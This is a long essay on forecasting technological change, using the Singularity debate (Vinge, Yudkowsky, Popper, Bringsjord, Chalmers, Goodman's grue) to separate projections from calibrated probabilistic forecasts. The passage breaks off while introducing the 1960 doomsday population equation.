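# Forecasting technological change from present evidence without claiming certainty

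## What a forecast claims, and what the Singularity is said to be

Technological forecasting means estimating from present evidence what machines and methods will exist at a later date and what people will be able to do with them. Most of it concerns modest questions, such as the price of batteries in ten years. Whether a technological Singularity will occur is a much larger question. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) described a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, which he attributed to the "imminent creation by technology of entities with greater-than-human intelligence". The threshold is the point at which such entities are created, after which some writers expect prediction to fail.

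Arguments about the Singularity tend to stall early. A forecaster says that smarter-than-human machines are likely this century, an objector answers that nobody can know the future, and the forecaster replies that she gave a probability and did not claim to know. People hold both positions. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) reviewed the case for "a substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100, while Vinge, in a 1995 interview in Elon University's collection of predictions, called things past that point "completely unknowable".

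The forecaster is right that calling an event likely differs from knowing that it will happen. But her probability still needs a basis, and the objector may fairly ask what it is. Explaining what would count as an answer requires a few terms.

### The basic terms

Suppose a builder has put up four floors of a ten-floor frame in eight weeks. She calculates that at the same pace the tenth floor will go up in week twenty. This is an extrapolation, which extends a pattern in past data to dates or values outside those data. If she tells her client that the frame will reach its full height in week twenty provided the pace holds, she has given a projection. A projection is a statement of what would follow if a stated trend or assumption held, with no claim that it will hold, so the client still does not know whether she expects the pace to continue.

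A forecast states how probable a future event or value is, given present evidence. To forecast when a building will be finished, a builder must account for what a calculation based on steady progress leaves out, such as slower work on the upper floors, a crane inspection, and the coming winter. She might then estimate a 40% chance of finishing by week twenty. Readers of technology curves often mistake a line drawn to show what steady growth would imply for a forecast by the person who drew it.

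A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. If the builder believes her own forecast of 40%, her credence is 0.4. The client, drawing on past experience with builders, may have a credence of 0.2 on the same evidence without making an arithmetic mistake. A stated forecast can also differ from the forecaster's credence, as when a builder with a credence of 0.4 says 80% because she wants the contract.

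An insurer can set a premium for a new customer without ever having seen them drive. If 50 of 1,000 comparable drivers made a claim last year, the insurer starts with a base rate, the frequency of an event in comparable past cases, of 5% and adjusts it for the other details on the customer's form. The insurer doesn't know whether this particular driver will crash, but few people conclude that insurance is impossible because nobody can know the future. That objection has more force for smarter-than-human machines, because there is no similarly large set of comparable cases.

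Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a weather service announces a 70% chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them. The weather on any one of those days does not show whether the service was right. People are often badly calibrated even about themselves. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011), the physicist Michael Nielsen cites a 1960 experiment in which people estimated the probability that they could spell a word correctly. When they said they were 100% certain, they got it right 80% of the time.

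Checking calibration requires numerical probabilities, and a phrase like "a substantial chance" doesn't give one. One reader will take it as 10% and another as 60%, and the writer can claim success under either. A forecaster who says "likely" is also making a claim about probability, but nobody can compare it with other forecasts until she gives a figure or a range.

### Uncertain and unpredictable

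An event is uncertain to a person whose credence in it is strictly between 0 and 1. Almost everything of interest in the future is uncertain in this sense, including tomorrow's weather. The objector treats uncertain events as if they were unpredictable, which is a much stronger claim.

Nielsen drew the distinction in 1998, in one of the comments the economist Robin Hanson invited for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He takes Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". Some events, such as the sunrise, are close to certain, but most predictions concern less certain events. On Nielsen's account, an event is predictable to a degree whenever we have reason not to give all possible futures equal probability. For example, nobody could be certain beforehand who would win the 1996 American presidential election between Bill Clinton and Bob Dole, but the information available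 before the vote justified a very high probability for Clinton, so the result was largely predictable.

The comment is unsigned in the online collection, and Hanson's index lists Nielsen among the people he invited but does not match names to texts. The attribution to Nielsen is based on one of Vinge's replies, which is headed "Michael Nielsen's commentary" and discusses two distinctive features of the comment, its term "Dominant AI" and its comparison of humans with bacteria. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), which reprints the comments of eight contributors, also names Nielsen as an author.

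Nielsen's test gives different answers depending on how one lists the possible futures. The six faces of a fair die have equal probabilities, so which face will show is unpredictable. But if the question is whether the die will show a six, the two answers have probabilities of 1/6 and 5/6, which makes the same throw fairly predictable. This dependence is useful because it shows that predictability belongs to a question, not to a whole period of history. Someone who calls the world of 2100 unpredictable has to say which question about 2100 they mean, and they may well be right about clothing and wrong about whether the sea will be higher.

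Nielsen's test also doesn't distinguish between even odds based on knowledge and even odds based on ignorance. A forecaster may give even odds on a coin toss because she has tested the coin, and on a chess match because she has never heard of either player. The difference affects what she should do next, since an hour of reading could greatly change her estimate for the match but not for the coin.

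Prediction also gets gradually harder the further ahead a forecaster looks. In a July 1998 mailing-list message, Hanson observed that this is true whatever the date of the forecast and the date it concerns. He contrasted this with the much stronger claim that something different happens to prediction at one special date. A forecaster can accept the gradual decline, and give wider ranges for later years, without accepting that there is a special date.

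Nielsen points out in his 2011 essay that anyone who gives an event a very high or very low probability implicitly claims to understand a good deal about why it will or will not happen. "I only stated a probability" is therefore a good defence of a forecast of 0.5 but a poor defence of 0.99, unless the forecaster can justify the number, as an astronomer can for the sunrise. An objector who moves from "nobody can know" to "so we can ignore it" is acting on a probability close to 0. That probability also needs an argument, and ignorance cannot supply one.

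### Three claims under one name

The subject of their argument is still unclear, because the word "Singularity" has acquired many meanings. Vinge took it as a metaphor from physics and mathematical modelling, where a singularity is a place at which a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. In his 1998 replies he says he does not expect anything to become infinite. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg counts nine meanings in the literature and finds three major groupings among them, which he credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with having noted in 1998. Some of the nine conflict, since some writers use the word for runaway growth and others for the moment when growth begins to slow.

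The best-known version of this division comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI who separates three Singularity schools and gives each a core claim and a strong claim. He advocates one of them, Intelligence Explosion, so his survey is not neutral, but one can accept the division without sharing his view.

Accelerating Change is the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, while people intuitively expect about as much change as they have already lived through. Change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The strong claim adds that this acceleration follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so one can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. But change can also accelerate over centuries in lurches and stalls, in which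 case the core claim would be true but dates read off a smooth curve would be worthless.

Vinge's school, Event Horizon, starts from the fact that human brains have produced all technological and social progress so far. Its core claim is that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from the present and be far stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman intelligence would do requires being at least as intelligent. In the same way, the school argues, predicting the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, requires playing at Deep Blue's level.

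Yudkowsky's own school, Intelligence Explosion, traces back to the statistician I. J. Good. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence would create a feedback loop in which people with better minds design even better ways to improve minds. In the strong form of the claim, the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, because each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size.

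Whether the feedback becomes an explosion depends on whether *k*, the average number of further improvements that each improvement triggers, is below 1. If it is, a single improvement leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) improvements, counting itself. That total is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and only something outside the loop, such as the laws of physics, stops the process. The core claim needs only that *k* be greater than 0, so a person can accept the feedback and reject the explosion. The two positions disagree about the size of *k*, which nobody has measured.

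Yudkowsky's main point about the schools is that their core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. Someone might describe 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast would contradict the strong form of Event Horizon, which allows no predictions about that period, and the strong form of Intelligence Explosion, on which progress would by then have left the old curve far behind. Yudkowsky describes these two conflicts. A third follows from the definitions, because predicting that the feedback will run all the way to superintelligence is a fairly specific claim about a period for which the strong form of Event Horizon rules out prediction.

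Yudkowsky is right to hedge with "tend to", because a forecaster who uses a smooth curve only to estimate when the threshold will be reached, and doesn't extend it further, does not contradict Event Horizon.

If the three strong claims exclude one another, at most one can be true, and a person's credences in them must not add up to more than 1. A reader who finds each about 50% convincing has therefore made an error, whatever the evidence. By contrast, if a person gives two of the core claims a credence of 0.7 each, and the truth of one would make the other more probable, her credence that both are true should be higher than 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, though it cannot exceed 0.7. Treating the claims as independent would make the whole picture look less probable than she thinks it is.

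A forecaster need not accept or reject the Singularity as one package. To use illustrative numbers, she might assign a probability of 0.9 to the claim that technological change feeds on itself, 0.6 to the claim that people will build smarter-than-human machines this century, and 0.2 to the claim that the resulting feedback would run away, while saying little about daily life afterwards. Critics who dismiss the whole subject as "geek religion", a usage that Yudkowsky lists and objects to, don't address any of these claims.

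Vinge made the same distinction in his 1998 replies, where he reduced his position to two statements. The first is that superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality if technical progress continues for another few years, and the second is that progress after it would be qualitatively less understandable than past progress. A person can hold both. The forecaster in the opening exchange was talking about the arrival of superhuman intelligence, while the objector's best argument is about what follows, so his argument could be entirely correct without changing her probability.

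### The order of the work

A forecaster who keeps these claims apart has six things to do, and their order matters because an early mistake spoils the later steps. For example, if a trend is about to end, careful error bars around its continuation will not make the forecast accurate.

1. Check that the question can be forecast. It needs an event that observers could recognise and a date by which it either has or has not happened. "Machines will transform everything" has neither.

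2. Test the trend, if there is one. A projectible trend is one whose past gives real support to its continuation, because what drives it is known or similar trends have continued. The builder's pace qualifies for the next floor or two, and less clearly for the tenth.

3. Attach error bars, meaning a range of values with a stated probability that the truth lies inside it. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls the Castle Bravo test of 1954, a thermonuclear bomb whose designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. A single expected figure gives the people downwind no idea how much worse things could be.

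4. Assign probabilities where no trend exists. Nobody can plot past arrivals of smarter-than-human machines, so the number has to come from base rates in roughly similar cases, from breaking the event into parts, or from the judgment of informed people. Where the evidence does not support a single number, an interval probability such as 0.2 to 0.6 is more honest.

5. Mark where knowledge stops. This means naming the particular questions on which the forecaster has no reason to favour one answer over another, and leaving the rest of the forecast standing.

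6. Score the result when the date arrives. One outcome says little about a forecast of 60%, so the forecaster needs a record of many forecasts, including some on questions that close within a year or two. A forecaster who writes only about 2100 will never find out whether she is any good at it.

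## Deciding whether a question about future technology can be forecast at all

### Planning already relies on forecasts

A port authority that buys a crane with a working life of forty years is betting on the size of ships, the cost of labour and the state of automation over that period. Its directors may decline to discuss these because nobody can know the future, but they still have to buy something. If they order a crane for today's ships and crews, the purchase makes sense only if ships and crews stay much the same. People who refuse to forecast usually fall back on present arrangements in this way, and so act as if little will change.

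A forecast that little will change needs evidence like any other. For most of history it would have been a good forecast. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, recalls Robert Heilbroner's thesis that until about the start of the eighteenth century nearly everyone expected the material conditions of life to stay the same. Technology was advancing too slowly for anyone to notice, so they were rarely wrong. The same forecast is less reliable now. Bostrom estimates that the world economy has doubled about every twenty years since the Industrial Revolution, and at that pace it would be four times its present size in about forty years.

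Bostrom holds that, strictly speaking, every meaningful decision requires prediction. A person drinks because she predicts that this will quench her thirst, and avoids a speeding car because she predicts that a collision would hurt. His examples show that everybody forecasts from evidence, but not that a forecast about the machines of 2060 is any good. The drinker has thousands of earlier drinks to go on, and the forecaster has nothing comparable.

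### Preparing without predicting

In a 2001 paper on nanotechnology that Bostrom quotes, Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz argue that preparing for the future doesn't require accurate prediction, and call the issue of predictability "irrelevant". They say a society prepares by building up knowledge to act on, learning from experience, watching the present closely and maintaining institutions that can adapt in time. Bostrom replies that all of these rely on prediction. Learning from experience helps only if the lessons will still apply, and watching the present helps only if it reveals something about the future. Someone also has to predict which institutions will be resilient.

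That reply shows that "irrelevant" is too strong a word, but Crow and Sarewitz could defend a narrower claim. They could grant that planners need general expectations, such as that old lessons will carry over, and still deny that planners need forecasts of particular technologies. A city can run a fire brigade without predicting which houses will burn, as long as it knows roughly how many fires to expect. Specific predictions about technology have a poor record, so a city that spreads its resources over many possible emergencies may do better than one that commits them to the emergency its experts expect. A confident forecast can also do harm, because officials who trust it may stop looking for signs that it is wrong.

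Bostrom accepts much of this. He recommends flexible plans and policies that work under a wide range of circumstances, and thinks simply reacting is sometimes sensible. But he argues that there may be traps ahead that people can avoid only through foresight.

Whether reacting is enough depends on how long the response takes and how much warning there is. Crow and Sarewitz's approach works for a city that can install car chargers in a few months, because the city can wait until electric cars appear on its streets. But the approach fails if a flood barrier takes fifteen years to build and a dangerous storm gives two days' warning, because the city must then either forecast or do without the barrier.

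A forecast of what lies beyond the barrier can be crude. Like Nielsen, Bostrom treats predictability as a matter of degree, and he considers the future somewhat predictable if we can rule out even one scenario. He also points out that predictability does not always fall with distance. We may be unable to predict where a traveller will be one hour after setting out, but easily predict that she will have arrived after five. Hanson's observation that prediction gets harder further ahead therefore has exceptions, mostly for questions about where a process ends rather than the route it takes.

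### Hume's problem and Popper's argument

A determined objector can challenge the drinker's forecast too. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies inferring that bread will nourish us tomorrow from the fact that it has nourished us so far. Logic alone does not, because we can imagine without contradiction that bread stops nourishing people. The past success of such inferences does not justify them either, because relying on past success already assumes the kind of inference Hume asked us to justify.

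Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone has solved the problem of induction. It applies equally to the sunrise, the boiling point of water and the price of batteries, so it gives no reason to trust astronomers but distrust technology forecasters. Anyone who trusts only the astronomers has to name a difference between the two subjects. One obvious difference is that technological change, unlike the motion of planets, depends on what people discover.

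The philosopher Karl Popper built an argument on this difference in *The Poverty of Historicism*. He used "historicism" to mean the belief that history follows laws of development that let us predict its course. In the 1957 preface, which the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, Popper wrote that he had already shown historicism to be a poor method and had since found a way to refute it. The core of the refutation has three steps.

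1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper then concludes that there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism collapses.

Antibiotics and atomic bombs make the first premise hard to deny. The second rests on logic. To predict in full a theory that physicists will discover in 2050, a forecaster would have to state the theory and the reasons for accepting it, which would mean she had already discovered it.

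The third step of Popper's argument follows only in part, because knowledge can influence history strongly without deciding everything in it. Popper himself says that his argument does not refute every kind of social prediction. Economists, for example, can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. The argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. This concession doesn't help technology forecasters much, since the growth of knowledge influences technology more than almost anything else.

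A better defence is that Popper's second premise is ambiguous. "How knowledge will grow" can mean what people will learn or how much better they will become at doing something. His logical point covers only what they will learn. A buyer can expect batteries to be cheaper in ten years without claiming to know which chemistry will make them cheaper. Proudfoot (2012) stresses in *Software Immortals* that Gordon Moore's projections of 1965 and 1975 concerned only computational resources at the level of the chip. They didn't describe the manufacturing methods that engineers would later invent to keep the trend going. Bostrom thinks computers will probably become faster, materials stronger and medicine able to cure more diseases, and he names no specific discovery in these forecasts. How often such trends persist is a statistical question that logic cannot settle.

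Occasionally a scientist can predict a discovery in some detail. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev described elements he expected to fill gaps in his periodic table, and in 1875 a chemist found one of them, gallium, with properties close to his description. This doesn't contradict Popper, because Mendeleev based his prediction on a pattern he already had. Popper's argument would apply to someone who tried to predict the periodic table before anyone had thought of it.

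Bostrom proposes a much broader forecast of the same type, the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. The way people pour determines where the piles build up first, but the box fills if they keep pouring. Bostrom says the conjecture could be false if some possible technology is too difficult to develop however long people try. Even if it is true, it gives no dates, and the forecaster still has to find out which technologies are possible. For this, Bostrom recommends what Eric Drexler calls theoretical applied science, working out from established physical laws what a system could do before anybody can build it. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did something like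 this in 1903, when he published the equation that governs how fast a rocket can go, 58 years before a rocket carried a person into orbit.

Popper's second argument is a stronger objection to sweeping claims about technology. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, he says that a law must be tested on new instances, which observing a single unique process cannot provide. Someone who has watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, will not foresee the butterfly. Someone forecasting battery prices can look at the prices of many other products, but someone who derives a law of accelerating change from the whole of human history has no second history to test it on.

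Perone's 2017 blog post, *The same old historicism, now on AI*, rightly applies Popper's criticism to futurists who claim scientific status for predictions of a Singularity by treating exponential curves as laws of development. Perone doesn't object to the predictions themselves, which he considers relevant to our future. A forecaster who claims no such law avoids the criticism. An article in Mises Wire mentions a similar defence of Marx, that Popper was wrong to call him a historicist because Marx described tendencies that are not inevitable. But someone who describes only tendencies, without ever saying how likely they are to continue, has made a projection and cannot later take credit for a forecast.

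### Prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch takes Popper's argument further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He reserves "prediction" for conclusions about the future that follow from good explanations, and uses "prophecy" for claims to know what nobody can know yet. In Russian roulette, a player who knows that the revolver has six chambers and one bullet can calculate a 1/6 chance of death, because no discovery during the game will change it. The fate of civilisation over a century depends on knowledge that people have yet to create, so Deutsch argues that nobody can calculate it in the same way. He remarks that people in 1900 had not conceived of nuclear power or the internet, so they did not even consider them unlikely.

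Jordan (1963) sets a lower standard than Deutsch. *Philosophy and Ideology* classes prophecy with lucky guesses, even when it comes true, because neither rests on evidence. Someone who extends a long, steady trend without knowing its cause has at least some evidence by Jordan's standard, but is prophesying by Deutsch's. A forecaster can meet Deutsch's standard without explaining individual events. The insurer in the previous section cannot explain why particular drivers crash, but can explain why next year's crash rate should resemble last year's, since roads and driving habits change slowly. A forecaster needs a similar explanation because, without any idea of what drives a trend, she cannot tell what could stop it.

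Deutsch's point could be extended to rule out every forecast about discovery. On the morning of 19 September 1994, the mathematician Andrew Wiles was close to giving up on repairing his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when he suddenly saw how to do it. If the person who knew most about the problem could not tell that he was about to solve it, an outsider's probability estimate may seem worthless.

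The example shows that nobody could have forecast the day of the insight, but people may still know something about broader questions over longer periods, such as how many of today's famous open problems mathematicians will have solved in thirty years. We can test a claim of complete ignorance by offering a bet. Someone with no idea whether a commercial fusion plant will be running by 2030 should be equally willing to take either side at even odds. If she strongly prefers one side, she thinks it is more likely, and we can ask her why.

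Deutsch's argument is strongest for outcomes that nobody has yet conceived. A forecaster in 1839 could not have given a probability for atomic bombs, because she had no concept of an atomic nucleus. In August 1939, less than a year after the discovery of fission, Albert Einstein signed a letter he had prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible. The bomb was still six years away, but physicists had already made the discovery it depended on. The same question can therefore be impossible to forecast in one decade and possible in another, so a forecaster has to explain what existing knowledge makes her question answerable now.

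### The charge that belief in the Singularity is faith

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, argue that people who believe in the Singularity have no proper basis for doing so, whether or not it happens. They define the Singularity as the arrival, within a century, of machines vastly more intelligent than people. They compare believing in it with believing in the Resurrection, since both events are weighty, unseen and remote in time. They don't claim that the Singularity is supernatural or that it won't happen.

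The paper distinguishes three standards for such beliefs. A rationalist wants a formally valid deductive argument whose premises are at least probable. An empiricist wants direct perception of the event, or of the beings involved. A fideist believes with little or no evidence. The paper grades premises on a scale from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, on which a claim is "counterbalanced" if a rational person would bet neither for it nor against it. The higher grades, in ascending order, are "probable", "beyond reasonable doubt", "evident" and "certain". A person is a fideist if every argument she has for her belief contains a premise that is counterbalanced or worse.

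They apply these standards to an argument that Good sketched in 1965 and the philosopher David Chalmers refined in 2010. The argument is that people will create human-level AI, which will create AI above the human level, which will in turn create superintelligence. The argument is valid, so its conclusion is true if its premises are.

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello show that the first premise is not certain. We can suppose without contradiction that the human mind performs computations that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can perform. An AI limited to ordinary computation would then never match it. They think this possibility is also grounds for reasonable doubt about the premise. Perception did not support the premise in 2012 either. At that time, they wrote, a sharp toddler could converse far better than any machine, and no machine could write the programs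 expected of students in an introductory class.

They say the believer's only remaining option is to claim that each premise is merely probable. They have not seen such humility among people who proclaim the arrival of superintelligent machines, and they deny that the premises are even probable. One reason is that AI, if we date it from Aristotle's logic, has had more than two thousand years and still could not match a mediocre novice at programming. They concede that this "isn't much of an argument". Their other reason is that believers cannot say what the difference between human and superhuman intelligence is. In a harsher 2011 abstract, Bringsjord and Bringsjord concluded that the belief is "not to be taken seriously" unless we welcome it as a religious view of the lowest order.

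Many forecasters already held the position that they mention as a way out. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, a 2003 reply to five critics, Bostrom defended assigning "substantial probability" to machines outsmarting humans within 50 years. One critic had objected that many AI researchers doubted the possibility of fully autonomous and conscious AI. Bostrom answered that their doubts were consistent with his claim, especially as many other researchers disagreed with them. Another critic thought that growing software complexity would cancel out gains in hardware. Bostrom conceded that software seemed the harder problem, but argued that a design modelled on the brain could tolerate errors as brains do. He also wrote that we understand very little about the consequences of such machines. "Substantial" is too vague to score, but someone who gives a probability, answers objections and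 admits ignorance is not behaving like a believer without evidence.

The scale also works badly with probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives the first premise a credence of 0.6, and each later premise 0.6 if the one before it is true. She meets the weakest rationalist standard because all three premises count as probable, yet the argument supports a credence of only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22, in its conclusion. Another forecaster gives 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. She fails the standard because her first premise is counterbalanced, but her result is about 0.41, nearly twice as high. The standard is for deciding when people may believe a conclusion outright. A forecaster with a credence of 0.22 or 0.41 doesn't believe it outright, so the charge of believing on faith doesn't apply to her.

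In a comment printed after the chapter, Vinge objects to its choice of standards. He writes that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics, and that the natural sciences combine reasoning with experiments that disprove as much as possible as quickly as possible. Since we can rarely run experiments on the future, he recommends that planners consider several scenarios and watch for symptoms and benchmarks. He tolerates some fideism among entrepreneurs, because without it there would be fewer failures but also fewer innovations. This justifies funding someone with an unreasonable belief, but doesn't give anyone else a reason to share it.

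The evidence of 2012 is out of date. Machines now converse fluently and write programs well beyond the level of an introductory class. Anyone who counted the toddler's superiority over machines as evidence against human-level AI must count its disappearance as evidence in favour, though not as proof that superintelligence will arrive. The toddler's superiority was also never strong evidence about the distant future. In *The Singularity*, his reply to 26 commentaries on his earlier article, Chalmers says that the gap between existing and human-level AI may cast doubt on claims about years and perhaps decades, but does little against his own claim, which concerns centuries. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello exclude a period of centuries as too long for their purposes, so they hold his argument to a deadline he had not accepted.

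Bringsjord gave the computational objection a fuller form in a separate paper, *Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle* (2012). As Chalmers summarises it, the main argument is that a system at the level of a Turing machine can never create one above that level, so ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence. A secondary argument places humans above that level and AI permanently at it. Chalmers makes four replies:

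- Computational class does not determine intelligence. Mice, apes and Einstein could all be at the Turing level, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near its upper limit.
- The theorem about creation covers only machines that work with their own resources and digital inputs and outputs. A machine that could manipulate non-computational processes in nature might use them to assemble something more powerful than itself.
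- There is little reason to think that humans are above the Turing level in the first place.
- If they are, then nature contains processes that make this possible, and engineers might build those processes into machines.

The first reply is the strongest because it works even if Bringsjord is right about what computers can create. On the third reply, Rapaport (2022) notes in *Will AI Succeed?*, his side of a proposed debate book with Bringsjord, that no argument for the uncomputability of cognition has won the general acceptance that mathematicians give to other proofs of this type. That doesn't show that cognition is computable, so a forecaster should leave some room for Bringsjord's view, but only as much as its probability warrants. If she gives a 5% credence to the claim that minds do something no machine can do, her credence in human-level AI cannot exceed 95%.

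Chalmers expects that researchers will probably be simulating single brain cells and the connections between them before 2100. He allows another century for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third century for its body and surroundings. He considers these estimates reasonable, but openly admits that such "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science". A reader may think them poor, since he offers no data for the length of any stage.

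The charge of faith does fit anyone who has settled on 2045 and would keep that date even if AI made no progress for the next fifteen years. It also fits people who are sure of the outcome. Proudfoot quotes the physicist Frank Tipler's claim that science now offers "precisely the consolations in facing death that religion once offered", and a person who needs that consolation has a motive to ignore contrary evidence.

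A forecast date that keeps moving is weaker grounds for suspicion. Bostrom observes that the expected arrival of advanced AI has receded by roughly one year per year, from before 2000 (Good, 1965) to before 2023 (Vinge, 1993) and then 2045 (Kurzweil, 2005). Because these forecasts came from three people with different arguments, the pattern suggests that writers on advanced AI tend to expect it too soon, but it doesn't show that any one of them refused to learn.

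Sceptics can be fideists too. Floridi (2015), in *Singularitarians, atheists, and why the problem with artificial intelligence is H.A.L*, criticises two "churches", one whose members believe in the Singularity and another whose members believe there are things computers cannot do. Someone who would assign zero probability to smarter-than-human machines whatever machines achieved is as much a fideist as the person with the fixed date.

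### A test for the question

A forecaster can check a question against three conditions before looking for a number. First, its terms must be resolvable, meaning that people who disagree about everything else could agree on whether the event had happened. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello raise this problem when they complain that nobody has defined superhuman intelligence. Vinge partly answers them. He imagines greatly speeding up a machine that passes Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He calls the result "weak superhumanity" and expects real superhuman intelligence to involve a lot more. Observers could check for weak superhumanity without a theory of intelligence, just as they could see Deep Blue defeat the world chess champion in 1997 without a theory of chess talent.

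The second condition is that the forecaster can say in advance what evidence would raise her probability and what would lower it. A vivid picture of the future does not count as such evidence. Perone quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's list of things that people pictured clearly during his childhood but never got, including domed cities, commuting by jet pack and nuclear-powered cars.

The third condition is that the outcome must not depend on the content of a discovery nobody has made yet. This condition is the hardest to apply to smarter-than-human machines. In Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022), Bringsjord says that the hard part is finding out which processes to run on the hardware, and that predictions based on speed reflect "some kind of hardware fetish". If he is right, the date depends on an insight we don't yet have. But Chalmers argues that engineers could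 copy a brain by brute force without much theoretical understanding, and that artificial evolution and machine learning could take routes quite unlike human intelligence. The arrival of such machines depends on an unknown discovery only if every route to them does. A forecaster who is unsure whether every route does can still give a probability, but it should be less extreme, and her range of dates should be wider. This test does not settle whether a probability for an unprecedented event means anything.

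| Question | Could observers settle it? | What could move the answer? | Does it turn on an unknown discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will battery packs cost half as much in ten years? | Yes, from published prices | Prices, material costs, new factories | No, since any of several improvements would do |
| Will one machine outperform experts at every task on a published list by 2050? | Yes, once the list exists | Results on the tasks, or a long stall | Disputed, because some routes may need no new theory |
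| What theory will unite gravity and quantum mechanics? | Yes, if physicists come to agree | Experiments that favour an existing candidate | Yes, unless someone has already proposed it |
| Will technology have transformed human life by 2100? | No | Nothing that people would agree on | Nobody can say until the terms are clear |

When a question can't be forecast, a forecaster can often replace it with a related one that can. She cannot say what theory will unite gravity and quantum mechanics if nobody has thought of it, but she can ask whether most physicists surveyed in 2050 will accept any such theory. She can then consider how long comparable problems took to solve and how many people are working on this one.

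## Telling a trend that will continue from a curve that merely fits

A curve's close fit to past prices is weaker evidence about future prices than it looks. To forecast whether battery packs will cost half as much in ten years, a forecaster usually plots past prices, finds a curve that passes close to them, and reads off its value ten years ahead. The fit shows that the curve describes the prices she already has, but whether it also describes future prices depends on facts about batteries that the plot does not contain.

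### Many rules fit the same observations

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the standard demonstration of this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose every emerald examined so far has been green, so we infer that all emeralds are green. Goodman calls an object "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green. By the same reasoning we should infer that all emeralds are grue, which means that any emerald first examined on or after that date will be blue.

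Both inferences go from "all observed emeralds are so" to "all emeralds are so", and both use the same stones as evidence, so their form can't explain why one is sensible and the other absurd. Goodman argued that we can't dismiss grue as an artificial word with a date built into it, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. Suppose "bleen" is the reverse of grue, covering blue things examined before 2050 and green things not examined by then. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen", so to them green would seem to have a date built into it.

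Goodman called a word like "green" projectible because we can rightly extend it from observed cases to new ones. He argued that this is because people have used "green" in many past inferences and never "grue". This doesn't help much in choosing between curves, because forecasters have long used several kinds that make incompatible predictions.

Anyone who fits a curve has the same problem that grue illustrates. Suppose the record so far is 1, 2, 4. If the rule is doubling, the next number is 8. But the rule (*n*² − *n* + 2)/2 also gives 1, 2 and 4, and then gives 7. Whatever fourth number you choose, some formula gives it after 1, 2 and 4.

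### The facts that justify an extrapolation

We can choose between 7 and 8 as the next number after 1, 2, 4 once we know what the numbers count. If they are hourly counts of bacteria that all divide every hour, we should expect 8. If they are the most pieces you can get from a pancake with zero, one and two straight cuts, we should expect 7.

The philosopher of science John Norton built a general account on this in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003). He argues that facts about the subject matter justify inferences from observed cases to new ones, and that no universal formal rule can. In one of his examples, if a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can infer that all samples do, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally share their melting point. If a few samples of wax melt at 91°C, the same inference is poor, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

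Critics object that chemists learned from samples that elements are uniform, so Norton has only moved Hume's problem back a step. Norton accepts that each such inference relies on facts that other inferences support, and philosophers disagree about whether this is a vicious regress. A forecaster can use the theory without settling that dispute. Like a chemist who has never heard of elements, she doesn't yet know whether any fact supports her inference. Before she extends a price curve, she needs to find out whether something about batteries makes past prices a guide to later ones, as being an element makes one sample of bismuth a guide to others, or whether the pattern may not carry over, as with samples of wax.

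For batteries, the relevant facts might be that manufacturers waste less material as they gain experience, that factories have yet to adopt improvements that already work in the laboratory, and that the raw materials cost much less than the finished pack. Each is a reason to expect prices to keep falling. The cost of the raw materials also sets a rough lower limit on the price, though that limit will fall if the materials get cheaper.

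### The doomsday equation

A curve can fit past data very well and still produce an impossible forecast. *Doomsday*, a 1960 article in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, used such a curve to calculate that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Von Foerster and his colleagues began with how other populations grow. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and space, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population levels off. They suggested that human populations differ because people communicate and form coalitions. A larger human population might be better at overcoming hazards and producing what it needs, in which case its growth rate would rise with its size.

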